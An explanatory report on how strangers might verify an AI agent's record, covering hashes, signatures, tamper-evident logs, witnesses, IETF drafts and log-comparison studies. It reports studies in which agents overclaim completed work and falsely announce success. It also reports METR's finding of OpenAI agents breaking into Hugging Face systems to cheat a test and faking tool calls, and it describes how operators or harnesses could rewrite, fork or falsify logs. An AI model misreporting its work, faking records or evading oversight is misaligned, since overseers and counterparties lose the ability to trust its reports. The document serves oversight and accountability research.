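# Can Strangers Verify an AI Agent's Past Conduct?

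## What a stranger would need to know

An AI agent is an AI model, with the software around it, that acts on someone's behalf through tools or online services. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that agents now carry out real transactions between organisations, mostly without a person watching. These agents repeatedly deal with parties who know nothing about them. An agent can offer such a party its record, meaning any stored account of what it did, whoever wrote it. How much the record proves depends on who wrote it and who is asking.

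An AI agent that buys parts for a small manufacturer might ask a new supplier to ship goods now and accept payment in thirty days. It writes that it paid its last 200 invoices on time and attaches a file listing them. If the supplier agrees, it is lending the price of the goods to a party it cannot see, but if it refuses every newcomer, it turns away good customers along with bad ones. When dealing with a human firm, the supplier might ask for references or buy a credit report, and registries that collect reports about agents are meant to serve a similar purpose. But this agent has offered its own history as the reason to trust it, so the supplier has to decide how much to trust the file.

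The manufacturer stands for the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its harness. The harness is the program that drives the model. It passes the model's tool calls to the bank's payment service or the mail server, returns the results, and usually logs these exchanges. The supplier stands for the verifier, a stranger who wants to check a claim about the agent's past without trusting the agent or its operator. The problem is the same if the verifier is itself an agent.

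### Why asking for the log does not settle it

The supplier could ask for more than a list, say the full log of every run since January, but the log would have the same author as the list. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it. Three keep a log that can only be added to, but the framework's own software writes it. The other thirteen have no such log. The paper calls a record hearsay if it is backed only by the software that produced it, after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

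According to *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), both the agent and its operator can make the agent's traces unreliable. If an agent misbehaves because of a bug or malicious instructions hidden in something it read, the same code that misbehaved also produces the traces. An operator with a motive can rewrite the traces before anyone else sees them. The manufacturer has a motive because it wants the credit.

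Even an honest manufacturer would not hand over the full log, because it shows what the manufacturer pays the supplier's competitors and perhaps its bank details. Any stranger will therefore see only an extract that someone on the other side has chosen.

A stranger would first need a more precise claim, because "paid its last 200 invoices on time" is too loose to check against any log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows from professional auditing and calls a claim about an agent auditable only when it fixes four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period in scope, the necessary records (which must be obtainable and each have a named writer), and the rule for reaching a verdict. The invoice claim fixes very little of this. "On time" might mean within thirty days of the invoice date or within sixty days of delivery, and a payment might count from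 when the agent sent the instruction or from when the money arrived. It is also unclear whether a disputed invoice counts. A checkable version would be something like "For every invoice the agent handled between 1 January and 30 June, the money reached the seller's account by the due date on the invoice, according to the sellers' invoices and the bank's statements."

Under Zhao's general rule, one authenticated late payment contradicts a claim that an agent always paid on time. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records include every payment in scope and that each one was on time. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

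### Five conditions

Once the supplier has put the claim in that form, it would be justified in relying on the record if five conditions all held. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

1. Identity: the record belongs to the agent now asking for credit. If this alone failed, the supplier would be lending to a newcomer on the strength of 200 payments that some other agent made.
2. Integrity: the record has not changed since its writing. If this alone failed, the supplier might be reading a file in which the operator turned eleven late payments into punctual ones last week.
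3. Accuracy: the record was true at the time of writing. If this alone failed, the supplier might take an entry for a payment when the harness had noted only the instruction to pay, which the bank went on to reject.
4. Completeness: the record omits nothing relevant. If this alone failed, the supplier might see 200 genuine, punctual payments and never learn of the forty late ones that nobody entered.
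5. Relevance: the record bears on what the agent will do next. If this alone failed, the supplier would have a faultless history of an agent whose operator replaced the underlying model on Monday.

Accountants have long distinguished some of these. The international auditing standard ISA 315, on which Zhao draws, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books contain every event). To test completeness, an auditor starts from independent sources, such as third-party confirmations, and traces them into the books, because starting from the books would reveal only events already recorded there.

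People who buy agents face much the same list as people who sell to them. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents' forecasts, considers a developer who shows a buyer an agent's results from a conventional benchmark. The buyer must trust the organiser to have recorded the predictions honestly, scored them correctly and reported all of them. The paper proposes keeping the history on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, so that the buyer can rerun the scoring. That suits forecasts, because the forecast itself can be recorded on the ledger. But a bank payment happens elsewhere, so a blockchain entry about it is just another claim by whoever made the entry.

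A more formal attempt comes from *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), which extends a proposal about research results to agents and defines a property it calls agent nonrepudiation. One first picks a designation D, a rule selecting the actions that need accounting for; here D(x) = 1 whenever x is a payment. A system has the property if, for every action xₖ that the agent executed with D(xₖ) = 1, the record contains an entry eₖ binding together three things:

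- the identity αₖ of the agent that acted,
- the content (ιₖ, ωₖ), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time,
- the position of xₖ in the order of the session.

Afterwards, if anyone, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of the three, a verifier will reject the altered entry and locate it.

That definition covers identity, integrity and a form of completeness, but the completeness extends only as far as D. If D picks out payments, the record can satisfy the definition without mentioning an invoice that the agent never paid, because no action took place. The definition offers an even weaker guarantee of accuracy. It ensures that nobody can later deny what the system logged at the time, but if the harness did the logging, that is only the harness's account of what happened. The definition deliberately doesn't specify a mechanism for meeting these requirements.

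Relevance is a different sort of condition because it is a forecast, which evidence about the past cannot establish alone. Otsuka and colleagues give reasons to think this forecast is weaker for agents than for people. The same model can produce different outputs from the same inputs. An operator can run many copies of an agent under one credential, or change its instructions and tools overnight. They conclude that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Credit adds more uncertainty, because whether the supplier gets paid in thirty days depends at least as much on the manufacturer's bank balance as on the agent's behavior. Two hundred punctual payments are decent evidence about both, as long as neither has changed.

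### Hashes and signatures

Most of the techniques for checking records rest on two pieces of cryptography, and neither needs much mathematics to follow.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of practically any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, one of the functions in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from NIST, the US standards agency, produces a 256-bit digest, usually displayed as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest. If one date among the 200 entries is changed, the digest will, with very high probability, change too. There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest, but it is computationally infeasible to find two that do, or to work back from a digest to a file that yields it.

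Suppose the supplier received the digest of the agent's payment file in January and the file itself in June. The supplier can run the hash function on the file and compare the result with the January digest. If they match, the file is identical to the January version, even though the supplier never saw that version in January. A digest that arrives together with the file gives no such assurance, because an operator who edits the file can compute a new digest for the edited version. The protection depends on someone outside the operator's control having held the old digest. A digest of a log's state at one moment is called a checkpoint, and tamper-evident logs are largely ways of producing checkpoints and giving them to other parties.

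A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and hands out the public one. The signer's software hashes the file and computes the signature from the hash and the private key. The verifier hashes the file again and uses the public key to test the signature against the new hash. Only the holder of the private key can sign, but anyone can verify the signature, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). The recipient can therefore show the signed file to a third party as evidence of who signed it, and the signer cannot easily deny signing it later.

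A signature is useful to the supplier, but only in limited ways. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, it provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. It doesn't show that the information is true. If the manufacturer's harness writes and signs "invoice 143, paid 3 March" when the money left the bank on 20 April, the signature still verifies. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital statements about people and things, warns: "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." A signature alone doesn't establish a date either, so the manufacturer could have written and signed all 200 entries this morning. It also doesn't show what else the signer signed or chose not to sign.

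In practice, the private key also has to stay secret, because anyone who steals it can produce valid signatures. The supplier also has to know whose public key it is using.

So it matters a good deal who signs. If each of the manufacturer's past sellers had signed a receipt giving the date the money arrived, the same mathematics would apply to statements from many separate businesses, few of which have any stake in whether the manufacturer gets credit. The supplier would still have to check that the sellers were real.

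Recent discoveries have raised questions about the mathematics itself. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging signatures under 1024-bit keys for RSA, one of the schemes in the NIST standard. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The agencies did not name the systems concerned. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that eight technology companies backed a faster move to schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

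A well-chosen signature is still useful today, but records that have to last may need more than a signature. If a signature scheme were broken in 2030, an attacker could then forge entries dated 2026. Genuine entries would need other evidence, such as a digest that a third party had held since before the break.

### Operator, auditor and stranger

Whether a record proves anything also depends on what else the person checking it can obtain. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' actions on their owner's hardware, separates the problem of knowing what an agent did from the problem of proving it to third parties.

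The manufacturer mostly faces the first problem. It has the harness's log, the agent's settings, its own bank statements and an inbox where unpaid sellers complain. The model provider may also keep a copy of every call, and Dai and colleagues retrieved such copies from one provider. To check whether the agent paid invoice 143, the manufacturer can open the bank statement. It can still make mistakes if it relies on the log alone, because a harness may drop events without leaving a visible gap.

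An auditor appointed by the manufacturer sees only what the terms of the engagement allow. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor receives three records: the agent's own log, a log of approvals from the server that grants permissions, and a log of deliveries from the mail gateway. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation click, which someone with only that log might have accepted as proof of approval. The gateway's log records the email's delivery, but the server's log contains no approval that covers it. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim.

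But the same firm owns all three systems. Zhao assumes that other teams run the server and the gateway, and that the team running the agent can't access either. An auditor who can interview those teams and inspect their access rights may reasonably accept this. The supplier can't make those checks, so it has no grounds to treat the three logs as independent of one another.

The supplier gets what the manufacturer chooses to send, whatever is public, and whatever third parties are willing to tell it. It cannot make the bank answer. Zhao advises buyers of agents to ask the vendor who writes each record, and whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain it. A customer negotiating a large contract can insist on this access, but a supplier weighing one modest order probably can't. It could instead accept a signed report from the manufacturer's auditor, though it would then have to trust the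 auditor rather than the manufacturer. That may well be an improvement, especially if the auditor has a reputation to lose.

The law will lead to more logging, but it won't necessarily let outsiders such as suppliers read the logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, and the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Whether a purchasing agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

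A stranger may also be unable to read records made by independent outsiders. In Figuera's design, each service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. This lets the owner, for whom the agent acts, follow its activity without trusting the operator that hosts it. In the purchasing example, the manufacturer is both owner and operator. The supplier could find encrypted entries in the public log, but it could read only those the manufacturer chose to reveal.

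## Integrity and tamper-evident logs

Of the five conditions, integrity is the one cryptography handles best. The supplier's January digest covered a finished file, but an agent's log keeps growing. An operator could publish a new digest of the entire log after every payment, but it would have to rehash everything each time, and a supplier would need the entire log to check one invoice. A hash chain avoids the repeated hashing, and a Merkle tree lets the supplier check an invoice without the entire log. Both make a log tamper-evident, which means that an operator can still edit its own files, but someone with the right outside evidence can detect the edit.

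### A chain of four invoices

In a hash chain, every entry contains the digest of the entry before it. Here are four entries from the manufacturer's log, with invented digests shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Payment | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice 151, due 10 May, paid 8 May | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Invoice 152, due 12 May, paid 29 May | 7c1e | a94b |
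| 3 | Invoice 153, due 1 June, paid 30 May | a94b | 03d8 |
| 4 | Invoice 154, due 5 June, paid 4 June | 03d8 | e5f2 |

The agent paid invoice 152 seventeen days late. Suppose the operator later changes "29 May" to "11 May" in entry 2. Anyone who hashes the edited entry gets a different digest, say 5b60, while entry 3 still contains the original digest, a94b. The check fails at the link between the two entries, but it doesn't reveal the original date.

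The operator can repair the link by writing 5b60 into entry 3. That changes the digest of entry 3, so entry 4 no longer matches and has to be corrected too. No entry follows entry 4, so the whole file now passes. The last digest is no longer e5f2, but only someone who kept e5f2 can notice the difference.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain of this kind in a prototype logger for agents. They edited or deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain exposed the change at nine of them. It missed the change to the final event, which has no successor. The 90% detection rate overstates the protection, because the test altered one event and left the later ones alone. If the test had also rebuilt the later events, the chain would have exposed nothing. Rebuilding all 10,000 events would take roughly half a second, since the prototype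 took about 48 microseconds to write and chain each one.

Signing the entries wouldn't expose a rebuilt chain, because the operator has the key and can sign the new version too.

An outside checkpoint would expose later edits to the log. Suppose the manufacturer's insurer received the digest e5f2 on 5 June. If the manufacturer then changed an earlier entry and rebuilt the chain, the result would no longer match e5f2. The supplier's January digest works the same way. The checkpoint doesn't cover edits made before 5 June or entries added since. When the supplier turns up in September, it has to get the checkpoint directly from the insurer and needs some reason to think the insurer isn't helping the manufacturer.

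### Checking one entry in a million

To check entry 2 against e5f2, the supplier also needs entries 3 and 4, and in a long log it might need a million later entries. In the late 1970s, Ralph Merkle described a better arrangement, now called a Merkle tree.

With four entries, one first hashes each entry to get digests a, b, c and d. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, one then computes H(a ‖ b) and H(c ‖ d), and finally hashes those two together:

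root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

The root is the checkpoint. To show that entry 2 is in the log, the operator gives the supplier the entry, a and H(c ‖ d). The supplier hashes the entry to get b, computes H(a ‖ b), hashes that together with H(c ‖ d), and compares the result with the root that the insurer holds. The two extra digests form an inclusion proof, which lets the supplier check entry 2 without seeing the other three entries.

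Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one digest to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for any of them contains 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A proof in a plain chain would need at least one digest for every later entry, so for the oldest entry in a log of that size it would be over 30 megabytes.

A Merkle tree also lets someone who holds an old checkpoint confirm that the log has only grown since then. For example, a log might have four entries in June, with root R₄, and eight in September, with root R₈. New entries go on the right, so R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ S), where S is the root of the four new entries. The insurer, which holds R₄, asks for S (the consistency proof in this case), computes H(R₄ ‖ S) and compares the result with R₈. If they match, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other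 log sizes can need more digests, but for a log of about a million entries the usual construction never needs more than 21, or 672 bytes.

### Different histories for different readers

Consistency proofs only compare a log with its own earlier versions, so they can't rule out a split view, in which the operator keeps two logs and shows them to different readers. The manufacturer might show its insurer, which also sees the bank statements, a log that includes the late payment, and show suppliers one that omits it. Because entries are only ever added to each log, every consistency proof either group requests would pass, even over many years.

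Bindschaedler and colleagues confirmed this by forking their prototype's log at ten positions. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of the forks, because each branch was valid on its own. Comparing each forked branch with roots already published elsewhere exposed all ten.

Readers can also expose a split view by comparing checkpoints. Two checkpoints signed by the operator that cover the same number of entries but have different roots are evidence of misconduct that anyone can check. But a supplier and an insurer who have never heard of each other are unlikely to compare checkpoints.

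Independent witnesses can check a log's consistency for the supplier. For each log, a witness stores only the size and root from the last checkpoint it signed, and it doesn't read the entries. When the operator presents a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old one to the new one, and adds its signature only if the proof passes. The supplier accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have co-signed it.

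The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses there are and how many might be corrupt. Suppose all readers rely on the same five witnesses and require three signatures. Two rival checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If readers required only two, the operator could take one history to two witnesses and another history to two others, and no witness would have broken any rule. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, any two accepted checkpoints share at least 2k − n witnesses. This overlap must exceed the number of witnesses who might be corrupt. To tolerate one corrupt witness among five, readers would need four signatures.

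Even when all the witnesses agree, they confirm only that everyone sees the same log. If the harness entered a false date, the witnesses will also co-sign it.

### From timestamps to public logs

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces linked hashes to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who in 1991 wanted to date digital documents without having to trust whoever dated them. In their scheme, a timestamping service builds part of each certificate from the one before, so it can't backdate a document without contradicting certificates that its other customers hold. They also described a version with no central service, in which the document's hash determines which other users must sign the date, so the author can't choose friends to sign. Witness co-signing spreads trust in a similar way.

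In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a logger for a machine that an attacker might take over. It authenticates each entry with a secret key, runs that key through a one-way function to get the next key, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and can't forge the morning's entries. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the starting key and checks the entries. This protects the owner against intruders, but it gives a stranger little protection against the owner, who could know the starting key and recompute all the later ones.

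In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach treated the logger as untrusted and used trees to produce short inclusion and consistency proofs. They estimated that proving one event was present in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, applied Merkle trees at internet scale to public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Domain owners have good reason to check these logs for certificates that someone else obtained in their domain's name. Agents' logs may be harder to police this way, because hardly anyone outside the manufacturer and its seller has a reason to check invoice 152. The supplier who will have a reason in September doesn't yet know that the log exists.

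Operators can leave a checkpoint in several places. A timestamping authority that follows the RFC 3161 standard signs a digest together with the current time. This shows that a file existed by then, but not that it was the only version. An operator could have two versions timestamped and later show whichever suited it. A transparency log puts checkpoints in a public order, but readers still have to agree on which log to use and whether to trust it.

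Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain, a practice known as anchoring. After every 100 events or so, a batch that the paper calls an epoch, the recorder computes a Merkle root Mₜ over the batch and combines it with the previous epoch's result:

Rₜ = H( Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁ )

The operator then sends the 32-byte root Rₜ to a small program on the blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous root. If the operator drops an epoch, the next pointer won't match anything. If it submits a second root for the same epoch, the first one counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

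Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, this leaves up to 100 seconds of events without an outside checkpoint. Batches of ten reduce that to ten seconds but cost $22.95 on the cheaper network. The team measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network, but the dollar amounts assume particular fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency.

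The local overhead is small and would not be noticeable next to a call to a bank. The full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The paper's summary describes the system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those totals include plain logging. Sealing an epoch, which happened once every 100 events, took around 30 milliseconds.

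The paper's guarantee is largely sound for events already anchored. The operator's recorder holds the key that submits roots, but the operator can't withdraw a root once the blockchain has settled it. The claim that outsiders can verify the record with "no trust in the operator" goes further than this guarantee. The supplier still needs the entries and proofs, which the operator stores. It also has to know which program on the blockchain is genuine, which the paper suggests the operator publish in a signed statement. An operator might also delay anchoring until it has seen how a payment turned out, and only someone watching the anchoring intervals would notice. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge all three dependencies. They accurately call anchoring the only configuration they evaluated that lets a neutral outsider verify without an intermediary agreed in advance, but they didn't build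 a version with a transparency log or timestamping authority for comparison.

### Who holds the key and the checkpoint

Several authors have proposed common formats for agents' logs through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal, not a standard, and expires after six months.

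Three drafts take different approaches. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packages a session's log in a single file with a program that checks it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for messages, tool calls and reasoning, with one signature over the whole record. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts SCITT, an IETF design in which a party registers signed statements with a transparency service and gets receipts back. The table compares them with the two systems.

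| Design | Who holds the signing key | Outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| AIVS, by Stone | Whoever produces the file; signing is optional | None required |
| Conversation records, by Birkholz and colleagues | Whoever signs the record | Optional receipt from a transparency service |
| SCITT profile, by Emirdag | The operator | An independent custodian holds the chain and signs receipts |
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | The operator's recorder | Roots on a public blockchain |
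| NovaFabric, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili | A key custodian | RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log |

AIVS has the widest gap between what it guarantees and what its mechanism can check. It claims in its abstract that any party can verify that every action is "accounted for and unmodified". But the hash for each action covers only seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash. It leaves out the action's inputs, outputs and errors. In the manufacturer's log, the hash would cover the agent's call to the payment tool and the time of the call, but not the payment details. The operator could later change the payee, amount or invoice number and every check would still pass, even against an outside checkpoint. Stone says the omission is deliberate because it lets users shorten outputs and remove secrets without breaking the chain. The draft nonetheless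 describes storing a program's source code in the inputs as "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran".

Stone also presents the chain as tamper-evident without a signature, but anyone who can edit an unsigned chain can rebuild it, as with the four invoices. In its security section, Stone does warn that an agent in control of its own logging can construct a fraudulent chain from the start, that timestamps are self-reported, and that nothing ties the key in the file to a known party. The checking program also comes inside the file, so a supplier who runs it is relying on a test supplied by the party under examination. Stone recommends a separately distributed checker for organisations that forbid running embedded programs, and a stranger would be wise to use it too.

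The first goal of the conversation-record draft is to assure that a presented record matches the conversation that "actually occurred". A signature can't do that, as Birkholz and colleagues effectively concede later when they write that a valid signature does not guarantee truthful contents and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. They add that, without a receipt from a transparency service, a signer could later dispute the date or claim that someone stole the key. The receipt is optional in their format, so a record can comply with the draft without an outside checkpoint.

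The format also puts a summary of the session, including the agent's vendor and the start and end times, in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, so a supplier who reads only the summary is relying on unsigned text.

Emirdag's profile gives a stranger more evidence. The operator signs a record of each important action, such as a payment, and sends it to the custodian within 300 seconds of capturing it. The custodian checks that the record follows the previous one and returns a signed receipt. The operator then can't rewrite the entry alone, because the custodian has the chain. If the custodian later alters the chain, anyone with an earlier receipt can detect it.

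But the draft also states that SCITT "guarantees" that two readers can't see different versions of the same chain. It assumes that the custodian is honest, and an honest custodian wouldn't show two versions anyway. Emirdag acknowledges that a custodian colluding with the operator could fabricate, suppress or modify evidence, and that readers who rely only on its receipts wouldn't detect it. Witnesses could reduce that risk, but none of the three drafts requires them. The custodian is also supposed to have no financial interest in the agent's behavior, so the supplier would want to know who pays it.

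NovaFabric combines several of these methods. It records an agent's run as a single package, sealed with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In tests, its verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. He calls the result "audit-grade", but says this is his own term for a set of features, not a certification. He also says that whoever holds the key can sign a false package that no later check would catch. The timestamp and log entry would stop that person from secretly replacing the package later, if someone else runs the timestamping service and the log. Outsiders are supposed to be able to verify a package with standard tools, but no independent verifier had tried this when the paper appeared in September 2026.

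In a test of bulk record collection with 314 machines in ten regions, NovaFabric lost no packages but accepted only about 62 requests per second, and the slowest 1% of requests took nearly 27 seconds or more. A large fleet of agents might therefore have to wait to deposit its records, which would give an operator more time to change them. Searching was faster, with 99% of searches through 10 million links between records taking at most 45.5 milliseconds.

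Most operators don't yet use designs like these. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tools for tracing agents in June 2026 and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident. Amazon's cloud service signs digests of its logs of customers' API calls, but these logs don't contain what a model received or wrote.

### AUDIT at the IETF

AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) is a broader effort at the IETF. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and each outside service keep records of their own behavior, linked by shared identifiers. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-refundable business-class ticket after three agents run by different parties have handled the request. The linked records should show which agent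 went wrong.

The draft keeps the store of records logically separate from the agent because an operator could disown any evidence that a self-recording agent gave to a third party. It also allows each agent to run its own store and exchange records with the agents it deals with, though Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the operator. Transparency logging and hardware-based attestation are both optional, so a system could follow the architecture without giving the supplier an outside checkpoint.

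In May 2026, Thomas Fossati objected in the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* that the proposal seemed to overlap considerably with existing groups, including those working on authorisation and on the identity of software. On 22 May, Mirja Kühlewind requested a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether the IETF should take up a subject. The history of the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), lists it as declined on 6 July and gives no reason.

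The session went ahead at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside 90 minutes for use cases, a draft working group charter and half an hour of open discussion, and barred presentations of specific solutions. Flanagan (2026) mentions the session in an account of the meeting, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, and worries that shared identifiers could let services piece together what a person's agents do across different parts of life. As of early December 2026, the public record doesn't make clear whether the session led to a decision on forming a working group.

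## Accuracy and who writes the record

Tamper-evident logs preserve whatever their writer enters, including mistakes and lies. If the manufacturer's harness logs a late payment as on time and nobody changes the entry afterwards, the record has integrity but is inaccurate.

An entry can be false from the start because the model misdescribed what it did, because the harness dropped or garbled an event, or because the operator programmed the harness to record false information. A seal doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written, so the supplier needs to know who wrote it and what information that writer had.

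### Agents' accounts of their own work

Agents often describe their own work inaccurately, even when not told to deceive. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, then compared each agent's final report with the log of its tool calls. An agent got credit for a file if the log showed it had read even one line found only in that file. By this lenient measure, agents still skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in four out of five of those incomplete runs. In about half of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in about another quarter, its report didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

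Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

These rates come from only five scenarios, which the team made demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. An agent making a single payment has less opportunity to cut corners, but an agent reconciling 200 invoices and reporting that all are in order is doing something quite similar to the test.

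Developers have found the same problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures false claims of completion in its system cards (published reports on model testing) for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviors observed. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce o3's false claims by rewarding the model in training for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

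Asking another model to check the agent's account may not help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where a database shows whether the agent did the work. Among agent designs that explicitly announce completion, 75.8% of failures were false announcements. Models acting as judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

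In the file-review tests, the tool-call log exposed the false reports, so the supplier is better off reading the log than the agent's summary. But agents can sometimes interfere with the log too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents by METR, an independent evaluator. The agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

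### Records that only the harness writes

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would reveal that a log was false when it was first written. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and altered the software to write false records. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never made. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it revealed neither the omissions nor the false statements.

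None of the sixteen frameworks in their audit has a second writer, meaning a party outside the agent's and harness's control that keeps its own account of the same events. A language model judged each framework by reading its source code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and people rechecked other parts of it but not these verdicts.

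A harness can also produce a misleading log by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent discards the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the discarded reply nor the prompt. In 28 runs of the unmodified software, Dai and colleagues found that 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, spread across 19 runs. Most of the missing calls were sent in a group or contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects. A purchasing agent running on a harness with this fault might try to pay the wrong account, have the call rejected, and leave no record of the attempt in the log.

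Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, only 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. But the misleading records looked complete and orderly, so a reader couldn't have identified them.

### How well readers spot a false record

Dai and colleagues tested how much a careful reader could work out from logs. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes, and gave the logs to models from three vendors. The models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code.

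The readers were worse at judging their own evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on, and a mechanical rule identified who had written each passage. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to anything written outside the harness. Even when the researchers counted any tool output in the log as corroboration, although the harness had recorded it, the readers overstated the corroborated share of their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points.

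The team then removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Twenty people did the same exercise, with three judging each copy.

| Reader | Altered copies identified as altered | Unaltered originals wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

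Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it tended to flag everything, altered or not. The team had refined the changes until a strong model couldn't reliably pick the altered version when shown both side by side. Readers would probably do better with clumsier edits.

The results were more worrying for the records that aider had falsified while running. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 outright whether each record was faithful, it objected to all 14 with the invented statement. But it objected to only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, and to 5 of 13 honest records, so it could barely tell a record with an omission from an honest one. When they asked it only to explain what had happened, which is the kind of question a busy supplier is more likely to ask, it repeated the invented statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

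### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues next added a second writer. Software outside the harness kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. A checking program compared this ledger with the harness's log. Items found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and items found only in the log had been fabricated or rewritten. The comparison caught the falsehood in all 28 aider runs that had passed the hash-chain check.

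Harnesses also write some text, such as status notes, that never reaches the model. The checking program therefore needs a list of exemptions to avoid flagging accurate logs.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of five harnesses, some exemptions added after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with another vendor's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
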